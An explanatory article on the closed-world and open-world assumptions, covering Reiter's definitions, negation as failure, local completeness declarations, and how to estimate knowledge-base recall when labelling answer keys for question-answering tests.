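# The closed-world assumption in question answering and language-model evaluation

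## What the closed-world assumption says

The closed-world assumption is a convention for answering questions from a set of facts and rules. It treats any statement that the set neither contains nor implies as false. Under the opposite convention, the open-world assumption, the truth of such a statement is unknown. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter set out both in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), a technical report that became a book chapter in 1978. One of his examples is an airline database that records every flight and the cities it connects. Someone who finds no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse concludes that the flight does not connect them.

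That conclusion follows from a missing row and the belief that the database has a row for every connection. Without that belief, the missing row leaves the question open. Most people who use databases never notice that they hold it. In his 1999 review of the paper, Tomasz Imielinski credits Reiter with observing that queries in SQL, the standard database language, interpret a database under the closed-world assumption.

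The choice of convention also determines which answers count as correct in a question-answering test, where a person or a language model receives some facts and a question, and a marker compares the reply with an answer key. Two people can reason correctly from the same facts and still disagree, because one answers "no" when the facts don't settle the question and the other answers "can't tell".

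### Atoms, rules and derivation

An atom is a single statement about named things, such as "Bob is kind", with no "and", "or" or "not" in it. A rule yields a new atom whenever its conditions hold. Five lines from an example in Clark, Tafjord and Richardson's *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020), which trained language models on puzzles of this sort, are enough to show how the two work together:

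1. Bob is big.
2. Bob is round.
3. Big people are rough.
4. All rough people are green.
5. If someone is young and round, then they are kind.

Line 1 satisfies the condition of line 3, so Bob is rough. That satisfies the condition of line 4, so Bob is green. No further rule applies, so the process stops with four atoms: Bob is big, round, rough and green. These four are derivable, meaning each is either given or can be obtained by applying the rules to the facts.

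"Bob is kind" cannot be derived because line 5 requires Bob to be young, and nothing in the five lines indicates whether he is. Clark and colleagues use the closed-world assumption, so their answer key lists "Bob is kind" as false. "Bob is young" would also be false. Under the open-world assumption, both are unknown.

Bob does not meet the condition in line 5, but that does not make the answer "false", because line 5 gives one way of being kind and leaves room for others. The "false" comes from the convention about missing facts. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models follow stated rules about missing information, builds this into its labelling program, where a rule does nothing when its condition is missing.

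### Who does not teach B?

Reiter's central example is a small school with four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). The database has four entries, shown here as a grid:

| Teacher | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | teaches | teaches | |
| b | | teaches | |
| c | | | teaches |
| d | | | |

Under the open-world assumption, the answer to "Who does not teach B?" is "nobody", although almost anyone looking at the grid would say "c and d".

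Under the open-world assumption, an answer must be provable in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". So c is an answer only if "c does not teach B" can be proved from the four entries. It can't, because all four entries are positive and would still be true in a school where c taught every student. The entries establish only the four lessons listed and leave the other eight combinations of teacher and student undecided.

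The open-world answer "nobody" means that no teacher can be shown not to teach B. It is easily misread as meaning that all four teach B, which the table does not establish either. If the answer key contains only the word "nobody", a model that has drawn this unjustified conclusion will still get credit.

There are two ways to get the answer people expect. One is to add the eight missing combinations to the database as negative facts (a does not teach C, b does not teach A, and so on through d, who teaches no one). Ordinary proof then returns c and d. The other is to adopt the closed-world assumption, under which the missing combinations count as "no" without being written down. The answer is then all four teachers except a and b, who teach B.

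The subtraction also depends on the staff list. If the school employs a fifth teacher whom nobody entered, "c and d" may be incomplete. If "c" is another name for b, then c teaches B. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, treats these as separate assumptions. Domain closure is the assumption that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist, and the unique name assumption is that different names belong to different individuals. The distinction matters for a test with "who" or "how many" questions, because declaring the record of lessons complete does not also declare the list of teachers complete.

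### The definition in symbols

Let DB be the given facts and rules, let P be a predicate (a property or relation such as "teaches"), and let t be the name or names to which it applies. Write ⊢ for "proves" and ¬ for "not". Reiter first collects the negation of every atom that DB does not prove:

E = { ¬P(t) : DB ⊬ P(t) }

For a question that asks which names c satisfy some condition W, the two conventions then give:

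- open world: c is an answer if DB ⊢ W(c)
- closed world: c is an answer if DB ∪ E ⊢ W(c)

So closed-world answering is ordinary proof from an enlarged set of premises. In the school example, E contains eight negations, including ¬Teach(c, B) and ¬Teach(d, B), and the answer follows immediately.

The definition negates the statements that cannot be proved from DB, which may be fewer than those DB does not list. For a plain table the two sets are the same, but rules can make unlisted statements provable. Reiter gives an inventory example with three suppliers and seven parts, so there are 21 possible statements of the form "this supplier supplies this part". The database lists three of them. Under one rule, a firm called Foobar supplies all widgets, and under another, every supplier of a part also supplies its subparts. With these rules, eleven of the 21 statements can be derived, so only the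 other ten go into E as negations. Foobar supplies four widgets but has no row in the supply table, so a script that labelled atoms by searching the text for a matching sentence would get all four wrong.

E can be enormous, but answering a question does not require constructing it. Reiter proved that one can break a closed-world question into questions about single atoms, answer each by ordinary proof from DB alone, and combine the results by operations such as union, intersection and subtraction, as in the example of the teachers. The proof requires that DB and E do not contradict each other.

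Once E is added, either the atom or its negation follows for every atom. The open-world assumption allows atoms for which neither follows, and it also allows answers that are partly undecided. Suppose each of four people is in city B or city V, the first is in B, and the second is in V. An open-world reasoner asked where everybody is can place the first two but has to answer "B or V" for the others. Closed-world answers never have that form. Adding E to this database would produce a contradiction, and anyone writing an answer key with "or" in its facts has to guard against the same problem.

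### What the convention presumes

According to Reiter, the convention of leaving negative facts implicit presumes total knowledge of the domain. If the school's record-keeper did not know whether a teaches C, the blank in that cell would no longer mean "no", and applying the convention could produce a false statement. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* makes the same point about an airline schedule. A traveller who finds no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York rightly concludes that there is none. But if it were not known whether the airline flies direct from Vancouver to Chicago, the schedule would lack that entry too, and the same reasoning would yield an unjustified "no".

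The main reason to accept so strong a condition is that storing every negative fact explicitly is unworkable. An airline that serves 100 cities with 400 direct one-way connections has 9,900 ordered pairs of cities, so its database would need 9,500 entries for flights that do not exist. Reiter, who wrote that "most of what we know about any world is negative," found the same imbalance in a toy scene of blocks on a table. Its description contained five facts about what supports what, along with eight specific negative facts and seven general negative rules.

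This argument from economy shows only that the assumption is convenient. Whether it is true of a given source depends on how people compiled it. Reiter thought the assumption was warranted in most applications, and that seems right for the databases he had in mind, since an airline has good reason to list all its own flights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes a travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in a database and tells the client that there is none. The agent has tacitly assumed that the database is complete. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of an online AI textbook at artint.info, gives a plainer example in which a user reports only the light switches that are up, and the system takes the rest to be down. This works as long as the user has checked every switch and leaves out only those that are down.

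Writers and readers of ordinary prose seldom share an understanding that whatever the text doesn't state or imply is false. The local closed-world assumption applies that rule to only some kinds of fact and treats missing facts of other kinds as unknown.

### Two labels or three

A closed-world test has two labels, true and false. An open-world test has three: true, false and unknown. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, built both kinds from the same sort of puzzle as the one about Bob. To label a statement, their procedure derives everything it can and looks for the statement, then for its negation. The conventions differ only if it finds neither:

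| What is derivable | "Bob is kind", closed world | "Bob is kind", open world | "Bob is not kind", closed world | "Bob is not kind", open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is kind | true | true | false | false |
| Bob is not kind | false | false | true | true |
| neither | false | unknown | true | unknown |

The bottom row is easy to get wrong when writing the labelling code. The slogan "whatever you can't prove is false" applies only to atoms. Applied to every statement in a test, it would make both "Bob is kind" and "Bob is not kind" false, which is a contradiction. Under the closed-world assumption, "Bob is not kind" is true because "Bob is kind" can't be derived.

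Gelfond (1994), in *Logic programming and reasoning with incomplete information*, drew the same distinction by comparing classical logic with traditional logic programs. A consistent theory in classical logic divides sentences into provable, refutable and undecidable. A traditional logic program has the closed-world assumption built in, so it returns yes or no to every query and cannot express that information is missing.

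Fact-checking research has since adopted these terms. *When Verification Fails* (2026), on testing scientific claims against evidence, defines a closed-world standard under which a checker accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, and otherwise rejects it. Under the open-world standard, the checker rejects a claim only if the evidence explicitly contradicts it. If a claim says that a drug helps both mice and people, but the evidence covers only mice, a closed-world checker rejects the claim and an open-world checker does not. "Reject" can therefore mean either that the evidence contradicts a claim or that it merely fails to support it, so anyone reusing such labels needs to know which meaning applies.

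### Refuted, or merely underivable

In a three-label test, the label "false" requires explicit negation, which is a statement that something is not so, either given outright or derived by a rule. If we add a sixth line to the puzzle, "Bob is not young", then "Bob is young" is false under both the closed-world and open-world assumptions. "Bob is kind" remains unknown under the open-world assumption, because line 5 covers only people who are both young and round.

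Logic programmers use a railway crossing to teach the difference between failing to prove a statement and proving it false. The rule that a bus may cross if no train is approaching can mean that the driver crosses when there is no proof that a train is coming, or only when there is proof that no train is coming. The first version uses negation as failure, which treats "not X" as true when every attempt to derive X fails. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) explains that a working sensor can establish that the track is clear, whereas a broken sensor that sends no signal leaves the driver without evidence of a train. With the broken sensor, the first version lets the bus cross. In *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates* (2014), the driver crosses on proof of a clear track, waits on proof of an oncoming train,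 and listens when there is proof of neither. Under the closed-world assumption the third case never arises, because the driver concludes that no train is coming whenever there is no proof of one.

Gelfond's version involves a scholarship committee. A student is eligible with a high grade average, or with a fair average and minority status. A student whose average is neither fair nor high is ineligible. The committee interviews anyone whose eligibility these rules leave undetermined. Ann's file says that her average is fair and not high, but doesn't say whether she has minority status. Neither "eligible" nor "not eligible" follows from the rules and her file, so the committee should interview her. Under the closed-world assumption, the missing information would be taken to mean that she doesn't have minority status, so she would be ineligible.

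Current work on language models similarly distinguishes statements shown to be false from those that are merely unproven. *Clause-Factored Bilateral State Grounding and Scoped Passivity for Counterfactual Open-World Deductive Reasoning* (2026) describes a reasoning system with one channel for a statement's truth and another for its falsity. When both are near zero, the statement is unknown, and when both are active, there is a contradiction. Belardinelli and colleagues make a similar distinction through the order of their program's checks. The program first tests whether an atom is derivable, then whether there is an explicit negative. If both checks fail, it returns "false" under a closed-world convention and "unknown" under an open-world one.

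### Conclusions that a new fact overturns

Suppose the school adds the entry "d teaches B" to its table. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer to "who does not teach B?" shrinks from c and d to c alone. The four original entries are still in the table and still true, but the conclusion that d does not teach B no longer follows.

Ordinary deduction is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. In symbols, if Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ for any further premises Σ′. The closed-world assumption breaks this property because E depends on everything that DB fails to prove. When a new atom becomes derivable, E loses the negation of that atom, and any conclusion that depended on the negation no longer follows.

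Adding "Bob is young" to the original five lines of the puzzle about Bob makes line 5 apply, so Bob is kind. The closed-world label for "Bob is kind" changes from false to true, while the open-world label changes from unknown to true. The open-world change withdraws no earlier conclusion, because "unknown" meant only that neither answer followed from the lines. Under the open-world assumption, extra facts can settle an open question but cannot remove an existing proof.

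For a test author, this means that adding a sentence to a passage, whether as a distractor or to make it read more naturally, can reverse the correct closed-world answer to a question written earlier. Reiter described the general problem using a travel-planning program that assumes, without other information, that a customer is starting from Palo Alto, plans the whole trip, and then learns that the starting point is Los Angeles. He proposed storing with each conclusion the assumptions that support it, so that the program can find and delete whatever a new fact undermines. ClosureBench's answer key does a simpler version of this by recording whether each label came from a derivation, an explicit negative or a missing fact. If an edit only adds facts, the test author needs to recompute just the closed-world labels that rest on a missing fact.

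## Deciding whether a missing fact may be read as false

Someone writing a puzzle about an invented character can stipulate that whatever the text leaves out is false. With a real timetable, staff list or news article, that stipulation may be untrue, and the answer key will then contain wrong answers. A missing fact supports "no" only if the source is complete, meaning that it contains every true fact of a given kind within some scope, such as one airline's flights, and that scope includes the query scope, the range of cases the question asks about.

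### Three flight lists

Suppose an airline called Norda and several competitors fly from two airports, Easton and Weston. Someone building a test has three sources for next Sunday: a traveller's notes on some departures, Norda's full timetable, and Easton airport's full timetable, which covers every airline. None of them lists a flight to Milby.

| Question about next Sunday | Traveller's notes | Norda's full timetable | Easton's full timetable |
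|---|---|---|---|
| Does Norda fly from Easton to Milby? | unknown | no | no |
| Does any airline fly from Easton to Milby? | unknown | unknown | no |
| Does Norda fly from Weston to Milby? | unknown | no | unknown |
| Does any airline fly from Weston to Milby? | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Norda's timetable covers one airline at both airports, and Easton's covers every airline at one airport. Someone with both timetables still can't answer the last question, because a competitor might fly from Weston and neither timetable would list that flight.

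A script that answered "no" whenever the flight was missing would fill all twelve cells with "no" and get eight wrong. This error is over-closure, which means answering "no" when the source does not justify it. A model that always answered "unknown" would get the other four wrong through under-closure, which means answering "unknown" when a complete source justifies "no".

Answering "yes" takes much less evidence than answering "no". If the traveller's notes are accurate, one Milby flight in them is enough for a "yes". Completeness matters for a "no" and for any answer that implies one, including counts and superlatives. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, that a knowledge base missing one astronomer can give the wrong answer to "who discovered the most planets?"

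Some kinds of fact have no complete list even in principle. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of Einstein's hobbies. He played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate was also a hobby of his. Counting a country's islands is similarly difficult because it is unclear whether islets and rocks count. Test-builders who want to be able to defend "no" as an answer should choose facts with a clear boundary, such as membership of the United Nations.

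### Declaring part of a source complete

Most sources are complete for some kinds of fact and incomplete for others, so treating a whole source as open or closed will be wrong for some kinds. The local closed-world assumption avoids this error, but someone has to declare which kinds of fact are complete.

Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built this into a planning program for a software agent that works with Unix files. The program keeps two databases, one for facts and one for declarations of where the facts are complete. The command "ls -a" lists every file in a directory. After running it on a directory called /tex, the program stores the files it found, together with a declaration that these are all the files in /tex. The declaration stands in for all the negative facts. To answer a question about a single atom, it works through three steps:

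1. If the fact database contains the atom with a truth value, return that value.
2. Otherwise, if a declaration covers the atom, return "false".
3. Otherwise, return "unknown".

The same steps will label a question-answering test, once step 1 also covers atoms that the rules make derivable.

A declaration that information is complete can stop being true when something changes. If the agent compresses a file in /tex, it still has the full list of files but no longer has all their lengths, because compression changed one of them. Moving a new file of unknown length into the directory has the same effect. Moving a file out does not, since the lengths of the remaining files are still on record. Similarly, if a story opens with a full staff list and people then join or change jobs, a list that is complete for Monday may be useless for a question about Friday.

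The scope of a declaration can also depend on other facts. Denecker, Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues, in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of a Theory for Locally Closed Databases*, call it a "window of expertise" and write it as a pair, a predicate and a condition:

LCWA( Telephone(p, t), Department(p, CS) )

This declares the telephone table complete for everyone in the computer science department. Bart Delvaux works there, and the table lists one number for him, so the answer to whether he has another is "no". The table lists two numbers for Lien Desmet, who works in philosophy, but whether she has a third is unknown. David Finner, a biologist, has no number in the table, but he may still have a telephone.

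Denecker and colleagues also describe a tax office in the Bronx whose database covers every car owner in the county. When an owner moves to Queens, the office keeps the record for a while to settle outstanding tax, so the database includes a Queens resident without including every car owner in Queens. A few entries of one kind are therefore poor evidence that a source includes all entries of that kind.

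### From complete tables to complete answers

A question often draws on several tables, or on part of one, so the test-builder has to work out whether the declarations cover the answer. Motro's 1986 conference paper, *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing*, treats this as a containment problem. A declaration and a query each describe a set of facts, and the answer is complete if the declared sets together contain the query's set.

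Motro gives the example of a music database declared to contain all recordings on the CBS label and all recordings of works by French composers. Requests for CBS recordings of Beethoven's Ninth and for recordings of nineteenth-century French works then have complete answers. If the declarations instead cover French and German composers, the answer to a request for all opera recordings is complete for composers of those two nationalities but may be incomplete for others. Motro stores the declarations as extra rows in the tables, with asterisks marking the columns they cover, so that ordinary query processing can carry them through to the result. If the declarations cover a request and the search finds nothing, the system can report that no such recording exists.

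Levy (1996), in *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases*, studied how to get complete answers from partly complete tables. Levy's 1999 patent, *System and method for obtaining complete and correct answers*, describes a test that checks whether inserting the rows that might be missing could change the answer. The patent's example has three tables. The first lists films with their directors and years and is complete only from 1960. The second lists every film now showing in New York, and the third lists every film that has won an Oscar, with the year.

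- *Who directed the films now showing in New York?* The answer may be incomplete, because a cinema could be showing a film from 1950 that the film table lacks.
- *Which directors have made Oscar-winning films since 1965?* The answer is complete. The query matches awards to films of the same year, so a missing film from before 1960 can't affect it.

The New York answer could still be complete. If every title now showing has a row in the film table, and each film has one director, no missing row can add to the answer. Levy gives a separate method for using the database's current contents to check whether an answer is complete.

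An incomplete database can return false answers to a query that uses negation, whereas without negation it can only leave out correct ones. Levy gives the example of a query for directors who have won an Oscar but none since 1965. If the film table lacked some films from the 1970s, a director who won again in 1972 could wrongly appear in the answer. That can't happen here because the table is complete from 1960 onward. Levy also calls the answer complete, which seems too strong, because a director whose only Oscar was for a 1950 film will be missing if the table lacks that film.

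The questions *Who has won?* and *Who has not won?* can therefore require different declarations, even when they use the same tables. Anyone who turns a positive test question into a negative one has to check again whether a missing fact may be read as false.

*Relative information completeness* puts Levy's test in a general form. A database D is complete for a query Q if Q(D′) = Q(D) for every permitted enlargement D′. Which enlargements are permitted depends on master data that are already complete. For instance, if a firm has a full customer list, an enlarged table of orders can't contain an order from anyone who isn't on the list. For a yes-or-no question, a test-builder can apply the idea by hand, trying to write down a fact that the source might be missing and that would change "no" to "yes". If such a fact exists, the label should be "unknown".

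### When nobody has declared a source complete

Large knowledge bases such as Wikidata, which volunteers edit, rarely come with declarations for everything they contain. Razniewski and colleagues define completeness by comparison with an ideal knowledge base that contains every true fact in the domain. For a given selection of facts, such as Marie Curie's awards, recall is the share of those in the ideal knowledge base that the real one also contains, and the selection is complete when recall is 1.

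Even when nothing declares a list in the knowledge base complete, the true number of entries is sometimes known. In the survey's example, Curie received 37 awards and the knowledge base lists two, so its recall for her awards is 2/37, or about 5%. If we know that she advised eight students and the knowledge base lists eight, then the list is complete, and anyone else, such as Louis de Broglie, was not her student. For an attribute that can have only one value, like place of birth, a single entry is enough to establish completeness.

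People who train or mine models on knowledge bases need false statements as well as true ones, but the bases contain almost no false ones. A common way to get them is the partial completeness assumption. Under this assumption, if the base lists at least one value of an attribute for an entity, the list counts as complete; if it lists none, the values are unknown. So if a base records one award for Curie and no pets, the assumption implies that she won no other award and leaves open whether she had any pets.

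The same example shows that the rule fails when an entry is incomplete. The survey's sample entry for Curie lists her Polish citizenship and her Nobel Prize in Physics, but omits her Russian and French citizenship and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A test built with the rule would mark the true statement "Curie was a French citizen" as false. In the telephone directory, the rule would make "Lien Desmet has a third number" false, when the right answer is unknown.

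How often this happens depends on the attribute. According to the survey, in experiments on Wikidata and YAGO, another large knowledge base, the rule worked very well for attributes that everyone has and that usually take one or a few values, such as birthplace, gender and nationality. Curie's citizenships are an exception. It's harder to tell whether a knowledge base lists all of someone's spouses.

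Other clues can supplement the rule. A list that has stopped growing over recent editions may be complete, and a person with a long Wikipedia page is more likely to have a complete entry. Page length was usually right when it indicated completeness, but it missed many complete entries. A system that used crowd-sourced examples to learn rules combining such clues reached F1 scores of 90% to 100% on nine of the ten attributes tested, all except spouses. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of complete entries found.

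A test-builder can also estimate a knowledge base's recall by sampling, with a method that biologists use to count fish. A biologist catches and marks seven fish, releases them, and makes a new catch the next day. If 40% of the new catch is marked, the seven were about 40% of the population, so the total is about 17. For a knowledge base, the test-builder can collect, say, 50 true facts and count how many the base contains. The facts have to be collected independently of the base, because it would contain every fact drawn from it. If it contains 40 of the 50, its recall is around 0.8, assuming that the 50 are typical.

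Researchers have estimated the true size of Wikidata classes by treating volunteers' edits as samples from the world. Let D be the number of members of a class already in the knowledge base, n the number of members that appear in a sample of edits, and f₁ the number that appear exactly once. The estimated true size is D / (1 − f₁/n). If volunteers keep mentioning new members, f₁ is high and the class is probably much larger than the knowledge base shows. With 200 members in the knowledge base and 20 of 100 sampled members appearing only once, the estimate is 250, which implies a recall of 0.8. The survey reports that such estimates converged on the true number for five of the eight classes tested.

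### How much a missing fact counts

An estimate of recall makes it possible to put a number on the inference from absence. Let p be the probability that a fact is true before anyone consults the source, and let r be the probability that the source lists the fact if it is true. Suppose also that the source lists nothing false. There are two ways for the fact to be missing:

- It is true and the source omits it, with probability p(1 − r).
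- It is false, with probability 1 − p. The source then never lists it.

The chance that an unlisted fact is true is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

P(true | unlisted) = p(1 − r) / ( p(1 − r) + 1 − p )

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.9, this is 0.01/0.91, or about 1%. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.3, it is 0.35/0.85, or about 41%, so the missing entry is only weak evidence that the fact is false. The table gives more values.

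| Prior probability p | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 47% | 8% |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that the fact is true divided by the probability that it is false. Failing to find the fact multiplies the odds by 1 − r. The odds fall to zero when r = 1, which is the closed-world assumption, and do not change when r = 0.

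If a fact was already 90% likely to be true, its absence from a source with a recall of 0.9 leaves the odds close to even. The prior probability depends partly on how the test-builder chooses the questions, so an incomplete source is less safe to use when the distractors are plausible. In the earlier example of an airline with 400 direct connections among 9,900 ordered pairs of cities, a random pair has a direct flight about 4% of the time. If the timetable has a recall of 0.9, an unlisted random pair has one only about 0.4% of the time. A test-builder who wants harder questions might instead choose pairs of big cities that seem likely to have a direct flight. If half of them do, the chance that an unlisted pair has one rises to 9%, and in a test with 1,000 unlisted pairs, about 90 of the "no" labels would be wrong.

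A source's average recall can also mislead, because r has to describe the fact in question. A biography that omits nine-tenths of its subject's awards would almost certainly mention a Nobel Prize, so leaving one out is strong evidence that the subject didn't win it, but very weak evidence in the case of a school prize. And if a source omits facts for a reason, as a company's website might omit lawsuits against the company, recall measured on other facts won't apply.

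In a strict three-label test, a probability as low as 1% that a missing fact is true doesn't justify the label "no". A test-builder who accepts such labels should report the resulting error rate.

### "I would have heard"

People make this kind of estimate without doing the arithmetic. In *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975) studied how people answer geography questions when they don't know all the facts, and built some of the strategies into SCHOLAR, a tutoring program. They call geography an open world, so if a database lists no American volcanoes, the right answer to "Are there any volcanoes in America?" may be "I don't know".

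Even in an open world, people know some sets well enough to say what is not in them, and those sets are closed for them. Most American adults can say that Moldavia is not a US state because they would recognise all the states. They may also know the countries of South America well enough to say that it isn't one of those, without knowing whether it is a country somewhere else. They can't rule out an American town called Moldavia, but they can rule out a major American city of that name. Narrowing a question can therefore turn "I don't know" into "no" if the person's knowledge covers the narrower range. Collins and colleagues point out that a set that is closed for one person may be open for another.

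People also assume, with little evidence, that their knowledge is complete. Asked whether Philadelphia is in New Jersey, one person replied that it is in Pennsylvania. That rules out New Jersey only if there is just one Philadelphia, and there is another in Mississippi. Collins and colleagues use the term "uniqueness assumption" for cases where someone finds just one value in memory and takes it to be the only one. The partial completeness rule is similar, but it also treats lists with several entries as complete. A two-year-old in their paper denied being a tease because she knew that she was a girl. Collins and colleagues suspect that people become less certain as they learn how many things can be true of someone at once.

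When people find no contradiction of this sort, they may fall back on a lack-of-knowledge inference: if it were true, I would know. Asked whether any South American country besides Venezuela had oil, one person answered "Not particularly" and added that only Venezuela was making money from it. According to Collins and colleagues, he recalled no oil elsewhere and assumed that most countries produce none. They say he also knew facts about the other countries that were less important than Venezuela's oil, so he reasoned that he would have known if those countries had oil too. He was wrong, since other countries were also making money from oil, though much less.

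SCHOLAR makes a similar comparison when asked whether Guyana produces rubber. It checks how much it has stored about Guyana's farm products and how prominent rubber is among the farm products of Peru and Colombia, two rubber producers. It can answer "no" more confidently when it has more detail on Guyana and when rubber is more important in the other two countries. Both are clues to r in the formula, the chance that the fact would have been on record if it were true.

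Gentner and Collins tested these two influences experimentally in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge* (1981). They began with a man who was sure he had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon because "It's not something that one would forget." Having no memory of shaking hands with an obscure diplomat would be much weaker evidence that it never happened.

In the first experiment, 14 undergraduates read short scenarios and rated how likely an event was, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). One concerned a niece who had seen an oriole and a starling. Had she ever seen a robin? In some versions the students also learned that she did not remember seeing one, and that she knew either a lot or very little about birds. The average results across ten scenarios were:

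| What the students rated | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Memorable event, memory not mentioned | 2.39 |
| Memorable event, person can't recall it | −0.97 |
| Less memorable event, memory not mentioned | 0.12 |
| Less memorable event, person can't recall it | −0.59 |
| Any event, novice can't recall it | −0.10 |
| Any event, expert can't recall it | −1.46 |

Learning that the person couldn't recall the event lowered the rating by 3.36 points for memorable events and 0.71 for less memorable ones. An expert's failure to recall also counted for more than a novice's. Both results fit the formula. Suppose a robin has a prior probability of 90% and a 99% chance of being remembered, while both figures are 50% for a wren. After a failure to remember, the robin's probability falls to 8% and the wren's only to 33%.

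The order of the memorable and less memorable events did reverse in the students' ratings, but the difference between the two kinds of event after a failure to recall was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, with another 14 students, the order did not reverse, although a failure to recall again lowered the ratings of memorable events more (by 1.53 points) than those of less memorable events (by 0.41 points).

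The second experiment also tested whether people judge expertise by how much someone can recall. If they do, failing to remember a robin should count more heavily against someone who remembers five other birds than against someone who remembers two. Instead, failure to recall lowered the average rating by 1.32 points when the person remembered two similar items and by only 0.63 when they remembered five. The longer list may have made one more item seem likely, but it raised ratings by just 0.15 when memory wasn't mentioned, too little to explain the difference. Gentner and Collins suggest that the extra items drew attention to the list and away from what the person knew. These readers did not treat a longer list as a sign of a more complete one. They were judging someone else's memory in a story, so the results don't show directly how people judge their own.

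### When an argument from ignorance is sound

Logic textbooks have long classed the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. In its bare form it runs: nobody has shown that X is true, so X is false. The trouble is that the same pattern supports the opposite conclusion, since nobody may have shown that X is false either. Philosophers who defend some of these arguments reply that the good ones have an unstated premise:

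1. If X were true, we would have found evidence of it.
2. We have found none.
3. So X is false.

This argument is valid, so the dispute is now about premise 1. A doctor who finds no fracture on a clear X-ray can defend that premise, but someone who has glanced at one page of a long report usually can't. A critic may object that the repaired argument no longer rests on ignorance, because asserting premise 1 means claiming to know how good the search was. That seems right, so premise 1 needs its own support. Someone who calls a list complete because nobody has reported a gap is supporting premise 1 with another argument from ignorance.

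In practice, premise 1 is seldom certain, so the graded version is useful. If there was any chance of finding evidence for X, and X was not already certain or impossible, then finding none makes X less likely. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false as a general claim about probability. But the change may be tiny. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.05, the probability of X drops from 50% to about 49%.

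Under the presumption of innocence, a court acquits when the prosecution fails to prove guilt, because wrongly convicting someone is worse than wrongly acquitting them. This is not an argument from ignorance, since jurors can acquit a defendant they think is probably guilty. Similarly, if a test instructs readers to treat every unproven atom as false, "no" is the correct answer for such an atom, whether or not there is any reason to believe it is false in the world.

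### What a speaker would have mentioned

Conversation gives people another reason to treat a missing fact as false. If someone asks Maria whether she has any brothers or sisters and she says "two brothers", the listener will conclude that she has no sister. Maria hasn't said so, but a cooperative speaker with a sister would have mentioned her. Philosophers and linguists call such a conclusion an implicature, meaning something an utterance conveys without literally stating it.

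Whether a missing fact may be read as false depends on the question being answered. If Maria says "my two brothers" when someone asks who helped her move house, she may well have a sister who was busy that day. A passage in a reading test usually has no question before it, so readers have to guess what the writer meant to cover. Razniewski and colleagues give the sentence "Marie Curie brought her daughters Irène and Eve to school". Literally, it establishes that she had at least two daughters, but most readers would also assume that she had no other children.

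Researchers have tried to train a classifier to detect when a text gives a full list. For training data, they took people for whom a knowledge base was complete and checked whether each sentence about them mentioned every value of an attribute. Across five attributes, the classifier reached F1 scores of 45% to 75%. It did better on whole paragraphs than on single sentences, because writers often spread a list over several sentences.

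Maria can also add "and a sister, actually" without contradicting her first answer, which she could not do if she had said "I have two brothers and no sisters." Her first answer makes a sister unlikely, but under the open-world assumption, whether she has one is still unknown.

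## Checking that the rules yield one consistent answer key

Even when a test-builder has good reason to treat missing facts as false, the resulting answer key can contradict the passage. Suchenek and Sunderraman (1990), in *On Negative Information in Deductive Databases*, give the example of a database with a single entry, "supplier S2 or supplier S3 supplies part P1." Neither "S2 supplies P1" nor "S3 supplies P1" can be derived from this entry, so the closed-world assumption makes both false, which contradicts the entry.

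A script that labels atoms one at a time won't detect the contradiction. It will mark each of the two atoms false and, if there is a question about the entry itself, mark that true. No possible state of the world fits all three labels. A theorem prover given the contradictory premises would do no better, because in classical logic every statement and its negation follow from a contradiction.

### Rules with at most one positive conclusion

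Reiter found a large class of databases in which this can't happen. The first step in checking whether a set of rules belongs to this class is to rewrite each statement as a clause, which is a list of atoms and negated atoms joined by "or". For example, "If someone is young and round, then they are kind" becomes "not young, or not round, or kind". A clause is Horn if at most one of its atoms is un-negated.

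| Statement | As a clause | Un-negated atoms | Horn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is round | round | 1 | yes |
| Young, round people are kind | not young, or not round, or kind | 1 | yes |
| Nobody is both young and old | not young, or not old | 0 | yes |
| Every parent is a father or a mother | not a parent, or a father, or a mother | 2 | no |

Reiter proved that a consistent set of Horn clauses stays consistent when the closed-world assumption adds its negations. We can show this by calling every derivable atom true and every other atom false. The given facts are then true, and so is every rule with one conclusion, because if its conditions are derivable, its conclusion is too. A clause containing only negated atoms could be false only if all those atoms were derivable, but then the original set would be inconsistent. The added negations are true because they cover exactly the atoms that aren't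 derivable. This argument fails for "S2 or S3" because the statement is derivable but neither S2 nor S3 is.

The Horn condition is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. If the database also contained "S2 supplies P1", the assumption would make only "S3 supplies P1" false, and there would be no contradiction. Reiter knew of no exact description of the databases that stay consistent.

Reiter also proved that purely negative clauses, such as "Nobody is both young and old", have no effect on closed-world answers when the database is Horn and consistent. Suppose Bob is young. Under the closed-world assumption, "Bob is old" is false with or without that clause. Under the open-world assumption, "Bob is old" is false with the clause and unknown without it. The same clause can therefore be a distractor in a two-label test and a necessary premise in a three-label test.

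This result also fails when a clause has two positive conclusions. Suppose Kim plays the violin, doesn't play both the violin and the piano, and plays the piano or the drums. It follows that Kim plays the drums, but only because of the second premise, which is purely negative.
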